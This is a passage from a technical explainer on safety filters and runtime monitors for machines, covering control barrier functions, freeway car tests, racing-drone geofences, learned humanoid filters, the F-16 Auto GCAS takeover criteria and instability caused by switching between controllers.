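| Gap | h | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 7.5 m | −1.50 | 0.50 | 8.00 |
| 40 m | 2.5 m | −1.83 | −1.17 | 1.33 |
| 37.5 m | 0 m | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

In theory, every positive α is equally safe, but the choice affects how the vehicle brakes. With a small α, it brakes early and steadily. With a large α, the filter doesn't change the policy's commands until the last moment, then moves the cap from mild acceleration to firm braking as the gap shrinks by 2.5 metres.

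### When no command satisfies the condition

Suppose instead that the car in front is moving at only 5 m/s and the gap is exactly 37.5 metres. The cap is then −13.3 m/s². If the brakes can deliver only 8 m/s², no command in U satisfies the condition and the quadratic program has no solution. The designer has to decide beforehand what the car should do in that case.

When no available command satisfies the condition, the natural choice is the one that comes closest, which here is full braking. The gap is then up to 4 metres shorter than the 1.5-second rule requires, but it meets the rule again after two seconds and never drops below 12.5 metres. An unsolvable program therefore doesn't always mean a crash. Strictly speaking, though, h = d − 1.5v is not a control barrier function for a car with real brakes, because every state in the function's set must have an available command that satisfies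 the condition.

Finding a function that passes is the hard part of the method, especially when the command affects the constrained quantity only indirectly, as when a drone must limit its position but can command only its acceleration. In principle, engineers can compute the largest possible safe set numerically with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. However, grid-based solvers are limited to machines with fewer than five state variables, according to *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025).

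### Filters that simulate or plan

Two relatives of the barrier filter avoid the need for a formula by looking ahead while the machine runs.

A backup-based filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, from the current state. It uses as h the margin at the moment when the simulated machine comes closest to breaking a rule. An implicit Simplex monitor runs the same simulation, but the filter also calculates how the margin would change if the state were slightly different. This gives the gradient, which the filter uses to solve the same quadratic program as before. The policy keeps partial control as the margin shrinks, instead of losing it all at once.

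The simulation has to be long enough. When Knoedler and colleagues tested a simulated Segway with 5 seconds of look-ahead, the filter accepted states from which it later failed. With 10 seconds, the safe region looked much the same as with 30. If the program checks the margin only every tenth of a second, the margin can reach its minimum between two checks, and the gradient can be badly wrong. Knoedler and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve through the checked points and take the curve's minimum.

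In every control period, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of commands instead of relying on a fixed backup manoeuvre. The sequence starts as close as possible to the policy's command, breaks no rule and usually ends in a state known to be safe. The machine carries out the first command, and the filter plans again. The sequence resembles the stored list in Black-Box Simplex, except that the filter computes it.

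| Filter | What the designer supplies | What the computer does in each control period |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier with a formula | A model of the machine and a valid formula for h | Solves one small quadratic program |
| Backup-based | A model that stays accurate for the whole manoeuvre, and a backup controller | Simulates the backup, finds the gradient, and solves the same small program |
| Predictive | A model that stays accurate for the whole plan, and usually a set of safe final states | Searches for a complete plan |

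The search takes up most of a predictive filter's computing time. According to Knoedler and colleagues, that time grows roughly with the cube of the plan's length, and for a nonlinear machine the search may settle on a plan that isn't the best. But the search can find a swerve where a fixed backup can only brake. A backup-based filter needs less computation, but its backup limits how permissive it can be. All three filters depend on the model. *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems* (Singletary, 2022) gives the need for a very accurate model as one reason barrier functions are less common on real machines than in theory.

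### A barrier filter on a live freeway

In *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?*, Gunter, Nice and colleagues (2025) tested how well the guarantee holds on a real car. Their filter enforced a minimum time gap, like the one in the example, and sent its commands over the car's internal network. In a supervised field test, they collected 1.17 hours of car-following data in congested traffic and checked whether the car stayed in the safe set, returned to it after another vehicle merged in front, and avoided collisions.

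The car did not strictly satisfy the first property. In episodes that began inside the safe set, the gap fell short of the required distance by as much as 3.4 metres, though 90% of the violations were smaller than 2 metres. When a merging vehicle had left the gap more than 5 metres too short, the car was on its way back to the safe set more than 98% of the time. The smallest gap in the test was 11.7 metres, so the car never came near a collision.

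Gunter and colleagues suspect that the car braked less than the filter specified, because they found differences between the commanded and the achieved output. In the earlier example, suppose the car is exactly on the edge of the set, closing at 3 m/s, and its brakes deliver only three-quarters of each command. h then becomes negative, whereas it would stay at zero with perfect brakes. The condition now requires harder braking, which partly compensates for the weak brakes. The gap is about 0.6 metres too short after two seconds and then recovers.

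The freeway results fit this pattern of small violations that the filter keeps in check. If an episode starts safely, the theorem rules out any violation, but only for a car that accelerates exactly as commanded. The filter still helped the real car a great deal, but the size of the remaining error had to be measured. Adding 3.4 metres to the required gap would cover everything in this data set, but 1.17 hours of congested driving is not enough to show whether it would cover a rarer event, such as a sudden stop on a wet road.

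An earlier test by the same group is a reason for caution about that number. For *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*, Gunter, Nice and colleagues drove a Toyota RAV4 around Nashville in December 2021 and January 2022, mostly on freeways, with a trained driver ready to take over. The filter used a 2-second rule and α = 0.1. It supervised a cruise controller that could not detect other vehicles, so the controller would have driven into any slower car ahead. In 1.9 hours of active control, the researchers recorded 106 episodes of car following.

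Of these, 55 began with the car already too close, for example because another vehicle had just cut in, and the car regained the required gap in all 55. No filter could have prevented these violations, since it controls only its own car. The model excludes only the other violations, which happened without a cut-in. The time gap fell as low as 1.17 seconds instead of the required 2, and the largest shortfall was 8.7 metres, more than twice the maximum in the later test. The two tests had different rules and traffic, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they show how much the worst case can vary between tests of an hour or two.

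Link Lab's *George Gunter*, a summary of Gunter's research, explains why a better model is only a partial cure. The original filter assumed that the car reaches a commanded acceleration instantly. When the researchers fitted a model with a lag to the recorded data, the new barrier function required the acceleration of other vehicles as well as their speed. Because a command now takes effect after a short delay, the filter has to predict what the car in front will be doing by then. The car must estimate that vehicle's acceleration from its sensors, which introduces measurement error in place of the model error.

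The group behind the two freeway papers later applied a barrier filter to a learned policy in a real deployment, which *Experimental Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Automated Vehicle Controller* (Gunter, Bunting and colleagues, 2025) describes. Neither freeway paper reports on a learned policy.

Two other supervised field tests suggest that barrier filters can work in traffic. *Integrating Safety with Performance in Connected Automated Truck Control* (2024) combined a controller for safe driving with one for saving energy on a full-scale truck. The truck drove safely while using up to 18% less energy on a closed track and up to 4.3% less on a public highway. Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025) filtered a human driver's steering in a test vehicle, which kept the vehicle between the lane boundaries.

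### Putting the error into the filter

A designer can assume that the model is wrong by a limited amount. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) takes this approach. Disturbances enlarge the set in which the machine is sure to stay, and the designer tunes how far that set may grow. Engineers can then test the vehicle, measure the violations and adjust the filter. The freeway data would allow a similar process.

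Knoedler and colleagues go further and include the errors in the simulation of the backup. Their robust filter simulates the backup manoeuvre 64 times in each control period, each with a different random sequence of disturbances, and keeps the worst result. Many of the disturbances are at the limits of what the designer considers possible, because the worst case often lies there.

They tested the robust filter on a small laboratory quadcopter, the Crazyflie. They modeled the drone as a point that accelerates exactly as commanded, and treated the real drone's departures from that model as a disturbance. Each simulation covered 5 seconds, and a laptop ran the filter 100 times a second. They generated six random flight paths and placed a circular obstacle where each path was densest, to encourage collisions. With α = 5, the robust filter kept the drone clear of the obstacle on all six paths.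 The drone collided on every path when the filter did not account for disturbances.

The researchers then varied α. The robust filter was safe at every value they tried. The ordinary filter also avoided the obstacle when α was small enough, because it started to brake earlier. The earlier statement that every positive α is equally safe therefore holds only for a perfect model. When the model is wrong, a small α acts as a hidden safety margin, and the designer may learn that α was too large only after a crash.

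The test covered only six paths around one obstacle. The robust filter has no complete guarantee either, because its 64 random samples can miss the worst disturbance. Its advantage was much smaller in simulations of a one-fifth-scale racing vehicle, where most of the benefit came from having any protection at all. An unprotected controller averaged 4.53 collisions per lap. A safety-oriented version of that controller averaged 1.23 with the ordinary filter and 1.13 with the robust one.

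### A virtual fence for racing drones

In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022), Singletary, Swann and colleagues used a backup-based filter to keep a human-piloted racing drone inside a geofence, a virtual boundary in the air. The drone had 7-inch propellers, and the filter ran on a 10-gram microcontroller.

Such a small computer has little capacity for computing gradients. Singletary's thesis describes a variant of the backup-based filter that doesn't need them. The motors receive a blend of the pilot's command and the backup's, and the backup's share rises from zero far from the fence to 100% at the fence. Unlike the quadratic program, this method doesn't find the safe command nearest to the pilot's, but it takes much less computation.

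In flight, the filter enforced the fence at speeds above 100 km/h. At 100 km/h a drone covers about 28 metres every second, so it would travel nearly 3 metres further if a correction came a tenth of a second late.

These supervised flights are good evidence that a backup-based filter can act fast enough on very modest hardware. The fence was a fixed boundary that the computer already knew, so the flights did not test the filter on obstacles that a drone has to detect for itself.

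### Learned filters for walking robots

Humanoid robots are the hardest case for all of these methods. A humanoid has dozens of joints, its feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground, and its motors can't directly stop it from falling, so few designers could write down its safe set. Designers often avoid this problem by treating the robot as a point that can change its velocity freely. They apply a barrier filter to the velocity command, and the walking policy follows the corrected command. Others filter the whole body, limit individual joints and links, or train a separate recovery policy and switch to it.

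Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, learn the filter itself, without a model or a formula for h. During training in simulation, one network learns to predict the harm Q(s, a) that follows from taking action a in state s, even if the robot does its best afterwards. In the humanoid tests, harm means the deepest penetration of any part of the robot into a protected area, such as the space around a person. A second network is the filter. It adds a correction to the policy's action, and training adjusts it to minimize

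‖a − a_policy‖² + λ·max(0, Q(s, a) + δ),

where a is the corrected action, δ is a safety margin and λ is a large number. If some action is safe enough, the second term can be zero, and the first pulls the correction toward the policy's choice. If no action is safe, the second term can't vanish, and because λ is large, the filter favors the action with the least predicted harm. The case that leaves a quadratic program without a solution therefore needs no separate rule.

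The researchers tested the filter on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, in 4,096 runs per method. In the first task, the robot followed walking commands near protected areas. The second task added a push at the start. A run counted as unsafe only if the robot entered a protected area, so a fall alone did not count. The return is the total reward, which measures how well the robot did its task. For the simple barrier, the table shows results for the setting with the most safe runs or, where two settings tied, the one with the higher return.

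| Simulated task | Measure | No filter | Barrier on a simple model | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Safe runs | 80.37% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Walking | Return | 2,428 | 2,182 | 2,365 |
| Walking with a push | Safe runs | 21.53% | 84.52% | 85.45% |
| Walking with a push | Return | 123.2 | 115.5 | 80.0 |

While walking, both filters failed in about 2 of the 4,096 runs, and the learned filter reduced performance less. After a push, the difference in safe runs is small enough to be due to chance, and the learned filter reduced the return much more because the robot gave up its balance to stay clear. In runs where every method failed, the deepest penetration averaged about 40% less with FAITH than without a filter.

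Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee because Q is only an estimate. The method also depends on settings that are not formally verified. In a much simpler simulation of a point moving along a line, the filter was safe in every run that began in a recoverable state, but in only 0.01% of such runs when the researchers cut the maximum λ to a quarter.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the same networks on a real G1, with boxes standing in for a person. The robot recovered its balance and avoided the boxes after a light push, and fell away from them onto its legs and torso after a stronger one. They describe these runs as qualitative, "without safety or harm statistics", and did not measure the effects of lidar noise or control and communication delays. The runs show that the learned filter can operate on a physical humanoid, but all of FAITH's safety rates come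 from simulation.

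## When to take over: early, late and too late

Every safety layer has a setting that determines how early it acts. In a Simplex switch it is the margin around the safe set, and in a barrier filter it is α. If the layer acts early, the machine performs worse and its users get frustrated. The small racing car, whose backup did most of the driving, is an extreme case. If the layer acts late, everything after the takeover has to go exactly as the designer calculated.

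Whether it is worse to take over too early or too late depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an elevator door. If it reopens when nobody is in the way, passengers lose a few seconds and can take the stairs instead, so designers accept many false interventions to avoid closing the door on someone. A fighter pilot on a low attack run can't accept an unnecessary climb as easily.

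### How delay and weak brakes use up the margin

The robot from the braking example moves at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 10 metres to stop. If 0.3 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the first effect of the brakes, the robot covers another 3 metres. If the floor is also dusty and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², braking takes 12.5 metres, and the robot needs 15.5 metres in total.

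| Distance in metres | At 5 m/s | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 5 m/s² with no delay | 2.5 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| Added by a 0.3-second delay | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Added by braking at 4 m/s² | 0.6 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Total | 4.6 | 15.5 | 56.0 |

Delay adds stopping distance in proportion to speed, while weak brakes add it in proportion to the square of speed. For this robot, delay adds more distance than weak brakes below 12 m/s and less above it.

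A monitor that ignores both errors triggers at 10 metres, and the robot hits the wall at 6.6 m/s. A monitor that allows for both triggers at 15.5 metres. On a clean floor with no delay, the robot then stops 5.5 metres short of the wall, which is a problem if its task requires it to go closer. The alternative to triggering earlier is to drive more slowly. If the robot's sensors reach only 10 metres ahead, its maximum speed is 10 m/s under the bare formula, but 7.8 m/s with both allowances.

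The margin can also be expressed as a time. At 10 m/s the robot covers 5.5 metres in 0.55 seconds, so the backup controller has to take over at least 0.55 seconds before the last moment at which perfect brakes would be enough. Engineers who chose the takeover moment for a fighter aircraft also measured the margin in seconds.

### Taking over from a fighter pilot

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the unconscious student out of a dive over Arizona. It overrides a human pilot, not a learned policy, so its record is not direct evidence about neural networks. But its designers had to decide when a backup should take control from a skilled operator who usually knows better, and they documented how they decided.

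It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a distracted, disoriented or unconscious pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012). *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2005–06 Defense Department review which found that the accident rate had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may pull the wrong way.

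Auto GCAS repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now.
3. It builds a profile of the ground the aircraft could reach, based on its position and current manoeuvre, and adds safety buffers.
4. It compares the predicted path with the profile.
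5. If the two touch, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

In Simplex terms, this is an implicit safe set. The map matters because a radar altimeter measures height above the ground directly below the aircraft and can miss a ridge ahead. The first version, from 1984, relied on a radar altimeter, and engineers added the digital map between 1990 and 1992.

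Auto GCAS ends the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot as soon as the computer finds that the aircraft will clear the terrain, so it stays latched only while the threat lasts. The pilot can also end the manoeuvre at any time, or start it by hand, which helps pilots who realise they have lost track of which way is up.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

The collision avoidance system has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last for practical reasons, though this order seems odd.

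A faulty takeover can kill a pilot who was in no danger. Hobbs and colleagues mention a navigation system failure that could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. To "do no harm", Auto GCAS therefore does not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed, during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The designers chose in advance to miss some interventions as a result, such as when a pilot passes out at very low speed.

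"Do not interfere" covers ordinary flying that looks dangerous. Under the wording in Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the pilot must be able to fly low-level missions, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in air combat and fly in close formation. Landings are also exempt, because an aircraft has to fly toward the ground to land.

This requirement ranks above preventing collisions because pilots can switch the system off. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reports that pilots quickly learned to tune out ground warnings, or switched the systems off, because so many warnings were false. Suppose one system prevents 98% of collisions when on, but pilots leave it off on half their flights, while another prevents only 90% but stays on. If the risk is the same on every flight, the first prevents 49% of all collisions and the second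 90%. The developers' paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011), also ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking proved critical to the system's acceptance.

### The 1.5-second budget

Before the designers could avoid nuisances, they had to find out what pilots would consider one. Hobbs and colleagues date the study that settled this to 1995, while Niedober and colleagues date the flight tests to 1997, after Sweden had joined the project.

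Pilots flew toward the ground at a range of dive angles, bank angles, speeds and g-loads. Each pilot started an aggressive recovery when they reached their own limit of comfort. After each run, the pilot rated the timing of the recovery, the anxiety it caused, and how precise and aggressive the manoeuvre was. The anxiety rating helped identify runs where the pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

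The researchers expressed the results as "time available", which is how long before the last possible moment a recovery begins. A recovery begun at that last moment would just scrape the ground. Earlier work had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but the same height leaves less time in a faster descent. An aircraft descending at 150 m/s loses 225 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 20 m/s loses only 30 metres.

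The study found that pilots accept a recovery if it is both aggressive and timely. An aggressive recovery uses much of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability, so that part of the criterion already accounts for differences between aircraft. The same timing could therefore apply to all of them, with the recovery starting when at most 1.5 seconds are available. By then an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the system does not interrupt a pilot who was about to act.

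The engineers then used the 1.5 seconds as an error budget. The terrain map, the sensors and the prediction of the recovery all have errors, and the buffers that cover them make the system act earlier. Together, the buffers had to fit within 1.5 seconds.

A simplified case shows how small the margin for error is. Suppose the computer's estimate of the time available could be wrong by up to e seconds in either direction. To be sure of missing the ground, the system has to act when the estimate falls to e, at which point the true time available could be anything from zero to 2e. The recovery is certain to be both safe and free of nuisance only if 2e is no more than 1.5 seconds, so e can be at most 0.75 seconds.

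If the error could be a full second, no setting would satisfy both conditions. Acting when the estimate reached 1 second would always be safe, but some recoveries would begin 2 seconds early and annoy the pilot. Lowering the setting to 0.5 seconds would eliminate the annoyance but start some recoveries half a second too late. The order of the requirements favors the lower setting, and this uncomfortable result explains why the project put so much work into better maps and predictions.

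### The pilot's choices

A single threshold doesn't suit every mission, so the pilot can choose between two modes. The "norm" mode has adequate buffers for most flying. The "min" mode shrinks them for low-level flight, which reduces both nuisance takeovers and protection. The pilot can also turn the system off, which Hobbs and colleagues list among the features that made pilots trust it.

That trust was fragile. During research on the system's development, one pilot remarked that a single false fly-up, meaning an automatic climb with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch it off. This was only one pilot's prediction, but other test pilots had similar concerns. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and found that they trusted the system mainly because it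 avoided false alarms, but also because its roll and pull-up matched their training. Test pilots know a system unusually well, so their views may not match those of pilots in an ordinary squadron.

The pilots also liked two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display, which move toward each other as a takeover approaches. Lyons and colleagues see a risk that pilots could use the marks to judge how much room is left and fly closer to the ground than before. They would then lose the margin that the system was meant to add, because its design assumes that pilots fly as they did without it.

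### The saves, and the missing counts

The system went through extensive supervised field tests before it entered service. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure, in a program that ended in autumn 2010. Fabara reports more than 2,000 automatic recoveries for the 2010 project. Engineers then adjusted the path predictions, recoveries and buffers to protect the aircraft in more situations and reduce nuisance activations.

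In the Arizona save of May 2016, which happened in daily operation, a warning alone would have failed. The cockpit warning called out "altitude" just before the aircraft passed 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover, and the system took over at about the time of the third call. According to Shapiro, the instructor couldn't tell at first whether the student or the computer had flown the recovery. The head-up display recording settled the question. *Auto GCAS*, a page on the system by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

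In the most recent count, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the company's ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December 2026 in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is now buying the system for its own F-16s.

The Air Force's latest dated count is older than the manufacturer's. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (April 2022) gave the Air Force's total as 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. The F-22 is a different fighter with its own version of the system. The number of F-16s is the same in both counts, so either no F-16 needed saving in more than four and a half years, or the manufacturer has been repeating an old figure.

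The number of saves also depends on who defines a save. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents, but Lockheed Martin considers only one a definite save by the software, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Popular Science reported that in the other two, over a test range in Nevada, the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft, though the Safety Center still credits the system with saving their lives.

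Still, the benefit looks real and large. Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet. By April 2022, less than eight years into service, it had saved 12 aircraft.

Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin appears to have published how many false fly-ups have occurred in service, or how many equipped aircraft have hit the ground anyway. The Air Force should have much of this information, because the system is required to record data about every automatic recovery. Lyons and colleagues describe the often-quoted figure of 98% as the share of historical accidents that the design should prevent, so it is a design target rather than a success rate from operations.

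The saves can't give a success rate without the missing counts. Twelve saves could mean that the system works every time, if there were no failures, or only half the time, if there were twelve. A list of F-16 crashes wouldn't be enough to work out the rate either, because many F-16s don't carry the system. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reported that Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up the installation after a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026. The two sides were still testing the new software in October.

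### What changes when a learned policy is flying

A threshold that suits one group of operators can fail with another, even when both are human. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, evaluated a NASA system of the same kind for light aircraft. It prevented 98.5% of ground collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. The researchers also took the recorded paths of more than 8,000 real flights, over 3,000 hours in total, and calculated when the system would have intervened had it been aboard. It would have intervened unnecessarily on more than 30% of the flights, especially near airports. The causes included practice landings in which the aircraft touches down and takes off again, training for emergency landings, and errors in the recorded altitude. A pilot who got unwanted climbs that often would surely switch the system off, and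 Hook and colleagues conclude that this version needs more tuning.

With a learned policy, part of the reasoning behind the 1.5 seconds carries over. The takeover must still come early enough to cover delay, sensor error and a weaker response than the model predicts. These errors belong to the machine and its surroundings, and they are the same whoever is steering. (False interventions that come from faulty sensors are a separate problem, which earlier or later triggering does not cure.)

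The upper limit was based on human comfort, so it does not apply to a neural network. Early takeovers don't annoy a network, and it can't turn the backup system off, although its owner can. A designer whose estimate might be wrong by a second could therefore choose the setting that is always safe and accept that some recoveries begin 2 seconds early. This would reduce performance, but the designer can measure the loss directly.

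The comfort threshold also served as a check on the pilot, and this function is harder to replace. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up with more than 1.5 seconds available, so when less than that remains, something is probably wrong with the pilot. Late braking doesn't indicate a similar problem in a policy trained for speed. Suppose the policy drives the robot toward the wall at 10 m/s and has learned to brake 12 metres away, with 0.2 seconds to spare. A monitor that triggers at 15.5 metres will take over on every approach, although the policy is doing what its training rewarded.

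It isn't obvious whether these would be false interventions. With brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the policy would have stopped 2 metres from the wall. On the dusty floor, with 4 m/s², it would have hit the wall at 2 m/s. The monitor can't detect which floor it is on, so it has to assume 4 m/s² on every approach. This problem rarely arises with Auto GCAS because pilots keep a margin of their own, which they widen in turbulence or poor visibility. A policy will do the same only if its training encouraged this.

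Frequent use also exposes the backup's weaknesses. If a recovery works in 98% of the cases that need it, a dozen cases will probably pass without a failure, but a thousand will produce about 20 failures. A success rate that is excellent for a rarely used backup may be too low for one that a policy uses every day.

Instead of a comfort study, a designer could run the policy in simulation and record how much time is available at each moment. If that time is often shorter than the machine's errors require, no trigger setting will both protect the machine and leave the policy in charge. Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing settings with measures that don't depend on anyone's comfort: how long the backup is in control, how much it changes the commands, how close to the boundary it acts, and how large the safe set is.

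A better backup can postpone the takeover without using up the margin. The F-16 has one recovery manoeuvre, so Auto GCAS must act when that manoeuvre is about to become impossible, even if a turn would still work. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) develops an alternative for large aircraft, which can't perform the F-16's manoeuvre. The computer predicts three or five escape paths and waits until all of them lead into the terrain, then flies the one that would take longest to hit it, with a time margin that leaves room to escape. Trombetta's team tested this on a real Learjet flying against digital terrain. Three paths were enough for an acceptable system, provided all three included a climb.

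## Chattering and instability caused by switching

A takeover doesn't change the learned policy, so if the monitor intervenes when the policy drives a robot toward a wall, the policy will drive toward the wall again as soon as it regains control. This repeated switching can cause two faults. Chattering is rapid alternation between controllers or commands near a safety boundary. Switching instability is motion that grows from one switch to the next, even though the machine would settle under either controller alone. Fixing chattering doesn't necessarily fix switching instability.

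### Chattering at a threshold

Suppose a robot moves toward a wall at 1 m/s under its policy and away from it at 1 m/s under its backup. The monitor makes 20 decisions a second, so the robot moves 5 centimetres between decisions. The monitor puts the backup in charge whenever the robot is less than 2 metres from the wall. The layer is unlatched, so the policy regains control at 2 metres or more. From 2.02 metres, the policy takes the robot to 1.97, the backup takes it back to 2.02, and the cycle repeats. The monitor switches 20 times a second for as long as the policy runs.

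The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using one threshold to take control and a different one to release it. If the backup takes over 2 metres from the wall and keeps control until 2.5, the robot needs half a second to travel each way, so the monitor switches only twice a second. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum had a similar gap between thresholds. But hysteresis doesn't get the robot any closer to its goal. The robot shuttles between 2 and 2.5 metres from the wall because the policy still drives it forward and the backup still drives it back.

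The example assumes that the robot can reverse instantly. If its acceleration were limited to 5 m/s², it would rock about 10 centimetres either side of the line and switch 2.5 times a second, even without hysteresis. Inertia therefore makes some chattering invisible in the robot's position. It does less to protect the parts that respond fastest, such as motors and gears.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that abrupt switching can wear out actuators, interrupt on-board components and make a car's passengers uncomfortable. Jäger and colleagues (2026) also mention actuator wear, and add that small fluctuations in the state are enough to turn a safety constraint on and off repeatedly. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) lists gearbox fatigue, heat and structural resonance, in which the switching rate matches a frequency at which the machine's frame vibrates. These are warnings, whereas the harm that researchers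 have measured in flight is to the machine's path. In two of the experiments below, chattering carried a drone out of its safe set.

### Two stable controllers, one unstable machine

The control theorist Michael Branicky gave a standard example of switching instability. Two numbers, x and y, describe how far a machine is from its target state, where both are zero. The two controllers produce these motions:

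- Controller 1: ẋ = −x + 10y, ẏ = −100x − y
- Controller 2: ẋ = −x + 100y, ẏ = −10x − y

In matrix form, A₁ = [−1, 10; −100, −1] and A₂ = [−1, 100; −10, −1]. Under either controller alone, the state circles the target clockwise on a shrinking ellipse. Each turn takes 0.2 seconds and brings the state 18% closer. The ellipse is √10 (about 3.16) times as long as it is wide, with its long axis along y under controller 1 and along x under controller 2.

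Suppose controller 1 acts when x and y have opposite signs (quadrants two and four), and controller 2 acts when they have the same sign (quadrants one and three). Each controller then moves the state from the short axis of its ellipse to the long axis. Just as the state would start to move back toward the origin, the other controller takes over, and the state is now on the short axis of a larger ellipse.

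| Time | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | 0 |
| After a quarter turn (0.05 s) | 0 | 3.0 |
| After half a turn | 9.1 | 0 |
| After three quarters | 0 | −27.2 |
| After a full turn (0.2 s) | −82 | 0 |

Each quarter turn multiplies the distance from the target by √10, less about 5% because the ellipse shrinks, for a net factor of 3.0. Over a full turn, the distance grows by a factor of 82. If the controllers swap quadrants, each quarter turn divides the distance by √10 instead, with the same 5% loss, and the distance falls to less than 1% of its starting value in one turn. The switching rule therefore causes the instability, and testing each controller separately would not reveal it.

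This machine switches about 20 times a second, as often as the chattering robot did. The robot stayed within a 5-centimetre strip, but this machine's state grows without limit. Counting switches therefore can't distinguish chattering from instability.

### How long a controller has to stay in charge

A dwell time prevents the growth if it is long enough. Under either controller, the distance from the target can grow by at most a factor of √10, when the state moves from the short axis to the long one. Meanwhile the ellipse shrinks by a factor of e^(−t). After t seconds, the distance is at most √10·e^(−t) times its starting value. If each controller stays in charge for at least τ seconds, the distance is smaller at every switch than at the one before, provided that √10·e^(−τ) is less than 1. This gives

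τ > ln(√10)/1 ≈ 1.15 seconds,

where the 1 is the rate of decay per second. For other machines the same argument gives ln(μ)/λ, where μ is the largest temporary growth under any of the controllers and λ is the slowest rate of decay.

With a dwell time of 1.5 seconds, the distance shrinks by at least 29% between switches. The bound is nearly exact for this example, because the distance can still grow by almost 1% between switches if the controllers alternate every 1.14 seconds. A long enough dwell time guarantees stability but isn't necessary for it. The rule with the quadrants swapped also switches 20 times a second, and it brings the machine to its target much faster than either controller alone.

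A long dwell time can greatly reduce performance, as it did on the delivery robot's square course. It can also reduce safety if it stops the monitor from intervening in an emergency, so designers have to choose which switches to delay.

A correctly built Simplex monitor limits the harm from repeated switching even without a dwell time. If it always switches before the machine leaves the backup's safe set, oscillations can grow only to the edge of that set, so the machine won't violate a safety constraint. The risk is greater when the monitor uses another trigger, such as a limit on current altitude or airspeed, or when the system switches among several backups.

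Safety filters have a similar weakness, although they never hand over control. In *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) analyze one of the simplest possible cases, with two state variables, a controller that is stable on its own, and one straight-line constraint. They show that the filtered system can still "oscillate or diverge while remaining safe". It can diverge because the constraint blocks off only one side of the plane, so the state can still grow without bound on the other.

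Kiss and colleagues work out exactly which settings guarantee that the machine reaches its target from every starting point. With any other setting, the filter creates a new equilibrium on the constraint boundary, and whether the machine reaches its target depends on where it starts. If the unfiltered machine tends to oscillate, the shape of the region from which it reaches the target also depends on the filter's gain (α in the barrier condition). An engineer who chooses α only to set how early the filter brakes may therefore also change where the machine ends up.

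### Why safety filters can chatter

According to Hobbs and colleagues, a filter that solves an optimization problem changes its commands smoothly, which "eliminates the effect of chatter". Ames and colleagues proved that the filtered command varies continuously with the state, which supports this claim. But a continuous command can still change very steeply, and a real filter recalculates it only at intervals.

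The weak point is in the barrier condition,

∇h·f + (∇h·g)u ≥ −αh.

The command u appears in the condition only in the product (∇h·g)u, so ∇h·g measures the command's immediate effect on h. Where this effect is zero, the condition does not depend on u, and the filter lets every command through. Where the effect is small, the limit on u can be looser than the motors' own limits. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig call the filter inactive in both cases.

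For example, suppose a small drone can move only up and down. Its height is z, its vertical speed is w, and the safe set is the inside of the ellipse where

h = 1 − 1.31(z − 1.125)² − 4w²

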